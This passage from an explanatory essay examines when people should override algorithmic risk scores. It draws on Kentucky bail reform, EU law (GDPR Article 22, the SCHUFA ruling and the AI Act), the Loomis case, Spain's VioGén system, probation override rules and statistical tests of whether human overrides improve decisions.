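Albright found evidence of this mechanism in Kentucky. Judges there already received a risk level of low, moderate or high by phone before they set bail. From June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation stayed the same, and a judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

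The recommendation gave judges no new information about risk, because it followed directly from a risk level they already had. Yet decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Part of that rise came from the law also requiring judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off, which suggests that it did more than inform judges about risk.

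Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could say that she had followed the legislature's advice. Albright also gives examples of officials being blamed when a decision departed from the risk assessment. In Milwaukee, a person given low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment.

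The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Judges may have treated the recommendation as a statement of how much risk the state was willing to accept, and followed it out of respect for the legislature. Or they may have found agreeing easier than giving even a short reason for disagreeing. All three explanations imply that whoever writes the recommendation has a lot of power over decisions that formally belong to someone else. Kentucky's recommendation covered 90% of cases, although judges had previously released only 32% of defendants without money bail.

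A recommendation can counteract a judge's fear of being blamed. Before 2011, a Kentucky judge who released someone took all the blame if the release went badly, while a needless detention had few consequences for her. A recommendation to release reduced that imbalance, but a recommendation to detain would have increased it.

### What European law requires

American malpractice law can make it risky to disagree with an algorithm, whereas European law mainly tries to ensure that people can disagree with one. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has several exceptions, and a similar rule covers the police and other criminal law enforcement agencies.

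European regulators say that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, so an organisation can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve whatever the algorithm recommends. In December 2023 the European Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender drew strongly on it.

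The judgment makes it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by putting a person at the end of the process, but it doesn't specify how often that person must disagree with the score. Frequent overrides don't show that staff are overriding the right cases, so it would be a mistake for an organisation to encourage overrides just to show that its staff do more than approve scores.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse an output. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This resembles the rule of disagreement, but it requires a second opinion on every match, not only on disputed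 ones.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says the EU postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and some decisions by courts and welfare agencies. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which generally include medical devices.

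Knowing about automation bias does not guarantee good oversight, as the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial show, and neither does having the power to override the algorithm, as the bail judges show.

### The Loomis case

The best-known American ruling on risk scores also relies on the judge's freedom to disagree. In 2013 Eric Loomis was convicted of two charges connected with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. The judge cited his high COMPAS scores and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision. Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that he could not examine the tool's secret workings and that a score based on group data had denied him an individual sentence.

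The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence on appeal in 2016, finding that other factors supported it and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the COMPAS score. It held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score and should feel free to disagree with it, but may not let it determine the sentence. It also required that courts receive a written list of concerns about the tool along with the score.

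Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, and judges have no reason to look at a score that may not change any. The objection is partly fair. "Inform but not determine" is a coherent rule, since a score could be one factor among several and change the outcome of a close case without determining sentences generally. But the rule is hard to apply, because a judge may not know how far a score has influenced her. The written list of concerns may not help much, since a warning about COMPAS's possible racial bias did not significantly change the accuracy of online workers who used the tool.

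### Can people do what the rules ask?

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals, court cases and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can spot an algorithm's mistakes, although most research suggests they cannot reliably do this. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which may be harder than making their own.

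Green also objects that oversight rules protect the wrong people. An agency can promote a tool as more accurate than its staff, then blame the staff when the tool fails. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, even though the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have checked the match, but they had not chosen the system. In medicine, Johns Hopkins researchers cited by Bettelheim found that people consistently consider physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

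Green would shift the burden from the individual to the institution. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show that people can oversee it in the way the agency intends. Researchers could test this first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use the tool. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology. The agency would also have to keep monitoring how staff used the tool. Some uses would be banned outright. For the rest, the tool's role would depend on its reliability and on how much individual judgement the decision needs:

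| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is not trustworthy | People mostly or wholly decide; use the tool only if research shows a benefit | People decide without the tool |
| Tool is trustworthy | The tool mostly or wholly decides | People mostly or wholly decide; use the tool only if research shows a benefit |

This would stop an agency from treating the word "override" in a manual as proof of safety. It would also be slow and test new tools more strictly than the practices they replace. Courts don't have to prove that their judges predict well without a score. If the judges predict badly, each year spent on testing and approval allows more needless detentions and more crimes by people the court should have held.

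Green's pessimism about oversight also fits some settings better than others. Workers in Allegheny County noticed many of the wrong scores their faulty tool produced because they had information the tool lacked. Before adopting a tool, an agency could check whether its staff will have such information.

### Why keep a human decision?

Green wants to keep people involved in these decisions. Officials such as judges and social workers have to apply general policies, often with conflicting goals, to situations that nobody foresaw. A tool that follows fixed rules cannot adapt to cases its designers did not anticipate. Green also cites research showing that people consider algorithmic decisions less fair and find it dehumanising to be judged by an algorithm. That is a reason to keep a person even where the algorithm is more accurate, although someone jailed for a month because of a human error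 might reasonably prefer the algorithm.

Keeping someone who can intervene also has a practical benefit, because staff who read the file may be a family's only protection while a fault like Allegheny County's goes unnoticed. Green argues that an agency should fix or abandon a tool it does not trust, rather than rely on staff to correct it, and that is right once a fault is known.

These arguments support different human roles. A judge who corrects the tool's predictions needs to be better than the tool at predicting missed court dates, at least in the cases where she steps in. She doesn't need to be better at this to respond to an unforeseen situation or decide how much risk justifies jail. A law that only requires a human decision does not distinguish between these roles, so it can give a judge the power to change a well-tested prediction when the defendant needs someone who can hear that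 his file wrongly includes another man's missed court date.

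## What should an organisation's rule for disagreements say?

Laws on human oversight mostly require that someone be able to overrule an algorithm. They rarely specify when that person should do so, who has to agree, or how to check whether the decision to overrule helped. Organisations have to answer these questions in their own rules, and police forces, probation departments and child protection agencies have answered them differently.

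### Which disputes to review

The simplest rule is to send every disputed case to a second person for review. This rule is easy to enforce, and staff can't avoid a review by deciding that their own dispute is too minor. But an agency with few reviewers has to select cases, and should pick those where a review could change the decision. These are not always the cases where the decision-maker's estimate and the algorithm's differ most.

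Shah and colleagues used this idea to choose which chest X-rays a radiologist should read when there wasn't time to read them all. Their method estimates how much a reading would improve the decision, given the harm of each kind of error. It did better than choosing the X-rays closest to the threshold, or those on which the model was least certain, when readings could often change the decision. When readings could rarely change it, the method did about as well as choosing the X-rays closest to the threshold. An agency without the data to make these estimates could therefore start with the cases nearest the threshold, which it can find from the scores alone.

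A rule can also require review for disagreements in only one direction. Allegheny County requires a supervisor's approval to close a report with a very high score, but not to investigate one with a low score. One-way review makes sense if one error is much worse than the other, or if a later step will correct one of them. An investigator who visits a family needlessly will usually find that out, but a mistaken closure is harder to discover because nobody visits the family.

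### When staff can only raise the score

Spain's police have a stricter one-way rule. Since 2007 they have used a national system called VioGén to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. The current rules are in the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), which took effect on 30 June 2025. An officer fills in a form, checking the woman's account against other sources where possible, and the system rates her risk as low, medium, high or extreme. Police must take certain protective measures at each level. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) reports that these range from occasional discreet checks to an alarm button or a guard at her home.

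Under the protocol, officers may raise the rating if they see signs of danger that the form does not cover, but they may not lower it.

Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case of the kind this rule protects against. In 2020, a court ruled against the interior ministry for failing to protect a woman who had reported her husband. The algorithm had rated her risk as low, and officers changed the rating to "not appreciated" without inquiring further. The current protocol no longer has that rating, and an officer who doubts a woman's story can't override the system to reduce her protection.

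Letting officers raise ratings but not lower them also has drawbacks. Suppose officers misjudge 100 of every 1,000 cases for reasons unrelated to the danger, half of them too high and half too low. If they could move ratings both ways, the wrong women would get extra protection, but the total amount of police work would stay about the same. If they can only raise ratings, the 50 overestimates add work that no lowered ratings offset, so officers have less time for the women in most danger. An officer who thinks a rating is too high might also change answers on the form to get a lower one, and the data would then not show the disagreement.

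In practice, few officers seem to have raised ratings. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic rating in 95% of cases. That figure predates the 2019 and 2025 protocols. Officers may have kept the rating because they trusted the system too much, rarely had anything to add, or had already reflected their views in the form.

Critics have recently said that the ratings are too low. Only 1,046 of 106,992 active cases, about 1%, had a high or extreme rating (Europa Press, *Interior sitúa en 106.992 los casos activos por violencia de género*, 2026). The regional government of Madrid has asked for an urgent review of the system for this reason (López Quiroga, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*, 2026). Critics also point to a leaked document showing that, of 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attackers, 14 had a low or unspecified rating.

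These figures don't prove that the ratings are too low. The psychologist in charge of VioGén estimated that about one in 10,000 women who report violence is later killed. Suppose 1% of women have a high or extreme rating and are 20 times as likely to be killed as the rest. Five out of six women killed would still have had lower ratings, because so many more women have them. But if the form does leave out important signs of danger, a power that officers use in 5% of cases is unlikely to make up for it. *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reports that the ministry has studied dozens of murders and attempted murders and is preparing a new protocol with additional risk factors, which the next government will have to introduce.

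An agency could get much of the same protection with less work by letting an officer raise a rating alone but requiring a supervisor's approval to lower one. This would stop one careless officer from removing a woman's protection, and police could still correct a rating that is clearly too high.

### Who approves an override, and what they see first

The San Luis Obispo County Probation Department's *LS/CMI General/Override Procedure* (2019) allows overrides that raise or lower the supervision level. Officers in this Californian county use the LS/CMI, a common risk assessment, to decide how closely to supervise people on probation. An officer who disagrees with the result emails a supervisor with a recommended level and a justification. If the supervisor approves, they record the direction of the change and the reasons for it in the case system. The supervisor must also explain any refusal.

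Requiring supervisors to give reasons for a refusal is a good idea, because it stops them from rejecting a request without considering it. But the supervisor reads the officer's argument first and may know and trust the officer, so the approval is not an independent opinion. The federal probation service also requires a supervisor's approval, and the discretionary overrides Cohen and colleagues studied still made predictions less accurate.

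A better procedure would have the supervisor choose a level from the file before opening the email. If that level differs from the one in the email, the supervisor can see whether the officer's new information explains the difference. This takes longer than reading an email, so an agency might do it only for overrides that would reduce someone's protection or take away their liberty. Even an independent supervisor will improve decisions only by being right about disputed cases more often than the tool is.

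Some agencies also try to limit how often staff override the tool. Federal probation policy, for example, says that overrides should be relatively rare. In a Canadian study that Cohen and colleagues cite, staff overrode the tool for 74% of young people who had committed sexual offences, always to a higher risk level. An agency with a rate that high should ask whether it has the right tool.

When an officer's override rate is high, it is better to check the overrides, or the tool, than to impose a crude fixed quota. A limit of 5% of cases per officer would stop a skilled officer from correcting a sixth error in 100 cases, while still allowing a poor one to make five bad changes.

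### What counts as a reason

Agencies often require a written reason for an override, and the wording of that requirement matters. In Ohio's child welfare record system, SACWIS, a worker must tick at least one listed reason and write an explanation before a policy override can go through. The ticked reasons are easy to count, so the agency could compare how overrides for different reasons turn out. The written explanation can include facts the list doesn't cover.

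A list can also lead staff to count the same fact twice. San Luis Obispo's list includes a serious current offence or earlier convictions, but the LS/CMI already counts criminal history. Federal officers counted drug and alcohol problems twice in much the same way. VioGén's rule is better here because it requires signs of danger that are not among the form's indicators.

Under San Luis Obispo's procedure, the seriousness of an offence is a reason to override in an individual case, but not for a whole category such as sex offences. The federal policy on sex offences did the opposite, with poor results. If an agency believes a tool underestimates the risk for a whole category, it should test that belief and adjust the tool, rather than have officers make the same correction thousands of times.

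A useful form would require the decision-maker to state what fact the tool lacks, how they know it, and why it changes the recommended action. A reviewer can check "He starts work on Monday, and his employer confirmed it by phone", but not "Seems settled". A decision-maker who disagrees with the threshold should say so separately.

People affected by a score may also be able to correct it. Only 35% of the women interviewed for Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* had learned their rating. The 2025 protocol requires police to tell a woman her rating and the most important indicators behind it, which gives her a chance to point out something the police missed.

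### When there is no time for a review

A rule that requires a second opinion needs to specify what happens until that opinion arrives. VioGén separates the immediate decision from the final one. Police must assess a woman's risk before she leaves the station so that protection can start at once. They then have up to 72 hours to redo the form as they learn more and complete the final version of this first assessment.

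The later assessments limit how long a mistake can last. If nothing new happens, police must reassess an extreme risk within 72 hours, a high risk within seven days and a medium risk within 30. The system assigns a new rating each time, so a rating raised by an officer does not last indefinitely. San Luis Obispo similarly allows temporary overrides of up to 90 days while an officer deals with a particular problem or gathers more information.

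The provisional decision should usually be the one that does less harm if it proves wrong and is easier to reverse. For a woman who may be in danger, that means more protection. For the man at the bail hearing, it may mean release, if the main worry is that he will miss a court date several weeks away. A pretrial officer can call his employer the next morning, and the court can still change his conditions. But if he had threatened to attack a witness that night, a check the next morning could come too late.

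Without a deadline for review, a provisional decision can become permanent because nobody reviews it. The rule should say who must complete the review, by when, and what happens if they do not.

### Checking whether overrides help

An organisation can learn a lot from overrides whose outcomes it sees. Suppose a court's threshold for recommending detention is a 25% risk of failure, meaning missing court or being arrested again. Staff release 400 people whom the tool recommended detaining, and whose scores predicted that 30% would fail. If about 120 fail, staff chose no better than picking 400 people with those scores at random. If only 72 fail, or 18%, staff probably knew something that the scores did not reflect.

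Chance could explain a small difference but not one this large. The standard error, which measures how much a rate typically varies by chance, is:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 400) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points

If staff had no useful information, the failure rate would be between about 25.5% and 34.5% in 95% of such groups. A rate of 18% is more than five standard errors below the prediction. A rate of 38% would suggest that staff were picking the wrong people.

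The court also needs to know whether the releases did less harm than detention would have. A threshold of 25% implies that a wrongful release is three times as bad as a needless detention, which we can count as one unit of harm. If 72 of the 400 people released failed, the releases did 216 units of harm (72 × 3), while detaining everyone would have done 328, one for each person who did not fail. If 120 failed, the releases did 360 units and detention would have done 280. Staff could have useful information and still be wrong to release people, if it lowered the group's failure rate but left it at 27%, above the threshold.

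The comparison is fair only if the tool is calibrated for people like these. If it overstates their risk and the true rate for people with these scores is 24%, a failure rate of 24% would show no skill. The court could check calibration using the cases of its most lenient judges, who release nearly everyone and so do little selecting. It should also record any extra help that staff arranged, since reminder calls could lower the failure rate even if nobody predicted failures any better.

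An agency's own staff can collect the data for a check, but outsiders should be able to repeat the calculation. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) reports criticism that researchers who work on VioGén with the Spanish government have also evaluated it.

### When the override hides the outcome

The same check doesn't work for overrides towards detention. Suppose staff want to detain 200 people whose scores predict a 20% failure rate. If the court detains them all, it will see no failures, whether staff were right about everyone or no one.

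The court could instead choose 50 of the 200 at random and release them, as the tool recommended. If about ten fail, as the tool predicted, staff added nothing to the scores. If 20 fail, staff had noticed a real danger, since 40% is about three and a half standard errors above the predicted 20%. Because the 50 were chosen at random, the court can also estimate roughly how many of the other 150 would have failed if released.

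Such a lottery would not jail anyone the court would otherwise have released, but it would release some people staff believe to be dangerous. A court could reasonably exclude anyone who had made a specific threat, but it would then learn nothing about overrides in those cases. Assigning cases to judges at random is less controversial, and it shows how well each judge decides overall, though not which of their overrides were right. The court could also have someone investigate a random sample of detention overrides, which could show how often the stated reason was false but not what the defendants would have done if released.

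VioGén has a related problem. If an officer raises a woman's risk rating and the man does not attack her again, police cannot tell whether the new rating was too high or the extra protection stopped him. The overrides that the Spanish rule allows are therefore the hardest to evaluate.

The ministry could more easily test the overrides it forbids, which are those that lower a woman's risk rating. Officers could record when they would have lowered a rating, while the woman kept that rating and all the protection that came with it. If these women were attacked again as often as others with the same rating and protection, the officers' doubts did not identify women at lower risk. If they were attacked far less often, the ministry would have evidence for letting a supervisor approve a lower rating.

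### Testing whether experts know more than the algorithm

A check of overrides uses only the cases in which staff departed from the tool. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that also uses other decisions. It compares people whose recorded facts are the same to see whether experts can still distinguish between them.

Alur and colleagues tried it on 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract, whom doctors had to either admit or discharge. The Glasgow-Blatchford score uses nine facts, including blood tests, pulse and whether the patient has fainted, to predict who will need treatment. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or came back to hospital within that time.

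By this measure, doctors were right about 55% of patients. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right about 60% and would have identified 98% of those who needed hospital care, while the doctors identified 99%. An administrator might conclude that doctors should follow the score.

The test gave a different result. Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts, and checked whether swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would change their accuracy. In 956 pairs it made no difference, because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. In the other 44, doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had needed hospital care. The doctors had admitted the patient who needed it in 42 of those 44 pairs.

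If the doctors had used only the nine facts, which patient in each of the 44 pairs received which decision would have been random. To test this, the researchers made 1,000 copies of the data and randomly swapped the decisions within pairs. The shuffled decisions were almost never as accurate as the real ones (*p* < 0.001), so the doctors evidently knew something useful that the score did not include. They may have known, for example, whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely.

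The result is strong, but the doctors' decisions may have affected the outcomes. An admitted patient can have an urgent procedure, while a similar patient sent home might recover without one and count as not having needed it. That would make the doctors look better than they were. Two things reduce this problem. Specialists, not the emergency doctors, usually decided on the procedure, and the records showed which discharged patients came back. A bail court has no such records for the people it jails, so it could not use the test in the same way.

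The test also needs pairs of people who match, or nearly match, on every recorded fact. Such pairs are easy to find with nine simple inputs but rare with hundreds. The test can show that experts as a group have extra information, but not that each expert does or, as Shah and colleagues point out, that the information improves decisions.

The test is most useful before an organisation writes its rule. If a large sample shows no sign that staff have information the score lacks, the organisation has a good case for restricting overrides. If staff do show signs of it, as these doctors did, the organisation should find out what that information is and whether it can be added to the score. Adding a question about blood thinners to the form, for example, might help every patient, including those whose doctor would have forgotten to ask.

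### Feedback, and the price of disagreeing

Some people are much better than others at knowing when to override, so an average for the whole organisation can hide both its best and its worst decision-makers. Collins (2018), in *People should use their judgment … except they’re often lousy at it*, quotes the business researchers Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson advising companies to "keep score" of human and algorithmic decisions. If overrides do worse than the algorithm, the first step is to tell people their true success rate. Experience may not teach them this. In one study that McAfee and Brynjolfsson describe, veteran purchasing managers predicted the outcomes of purchases no better than newcomers did.

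An individual officer's results mean little until they cover enough cases. If an officer has released 25 people with a predicted failure rate of 30%, the standard error is about nine percentage points, so an observed rate of 18% could easily be luck. It would take nearly 60 such releases for 18% to differ significantly from the prediction. Until then, a manager could discuss individual cases with the officer and report success rates only for the team. Feedback should also include overrides that turned out well and cases in which the officer deferred and the tool was wrong, because an officer who hears only about bad overrides will come to see overriding as dangerous without learning when it is justified.

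Staff can learn the same lesson from the procedure itself. If agreeing with the tool takes one click and disagreeing takes a form, an email and a conversation with a supervisor, busy staff will start to agree. This will prevent some overrides based on weak hunches, as the procedure is meant to do. But a caseworker with a modest, well-founded doubt may give up sooner than a colleague who is confident and wrong.

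An organisation can reduce this burden by having staff record their judgement before they see the score. The system can then refer disputed cases for review automatically, so nobody has to decide whether a disagreement is worth the trouble. The same records show whether the procedure is suppressing disagreement. If first judgements conflict with the tool in 20% of cases but staff override it in only 5%, three-quarters of the disagreements disappear before the final decision. A manager can then check a sample of those cases to see whether staff changed their minds for good reasons or just wanted to avoid the paperwork.
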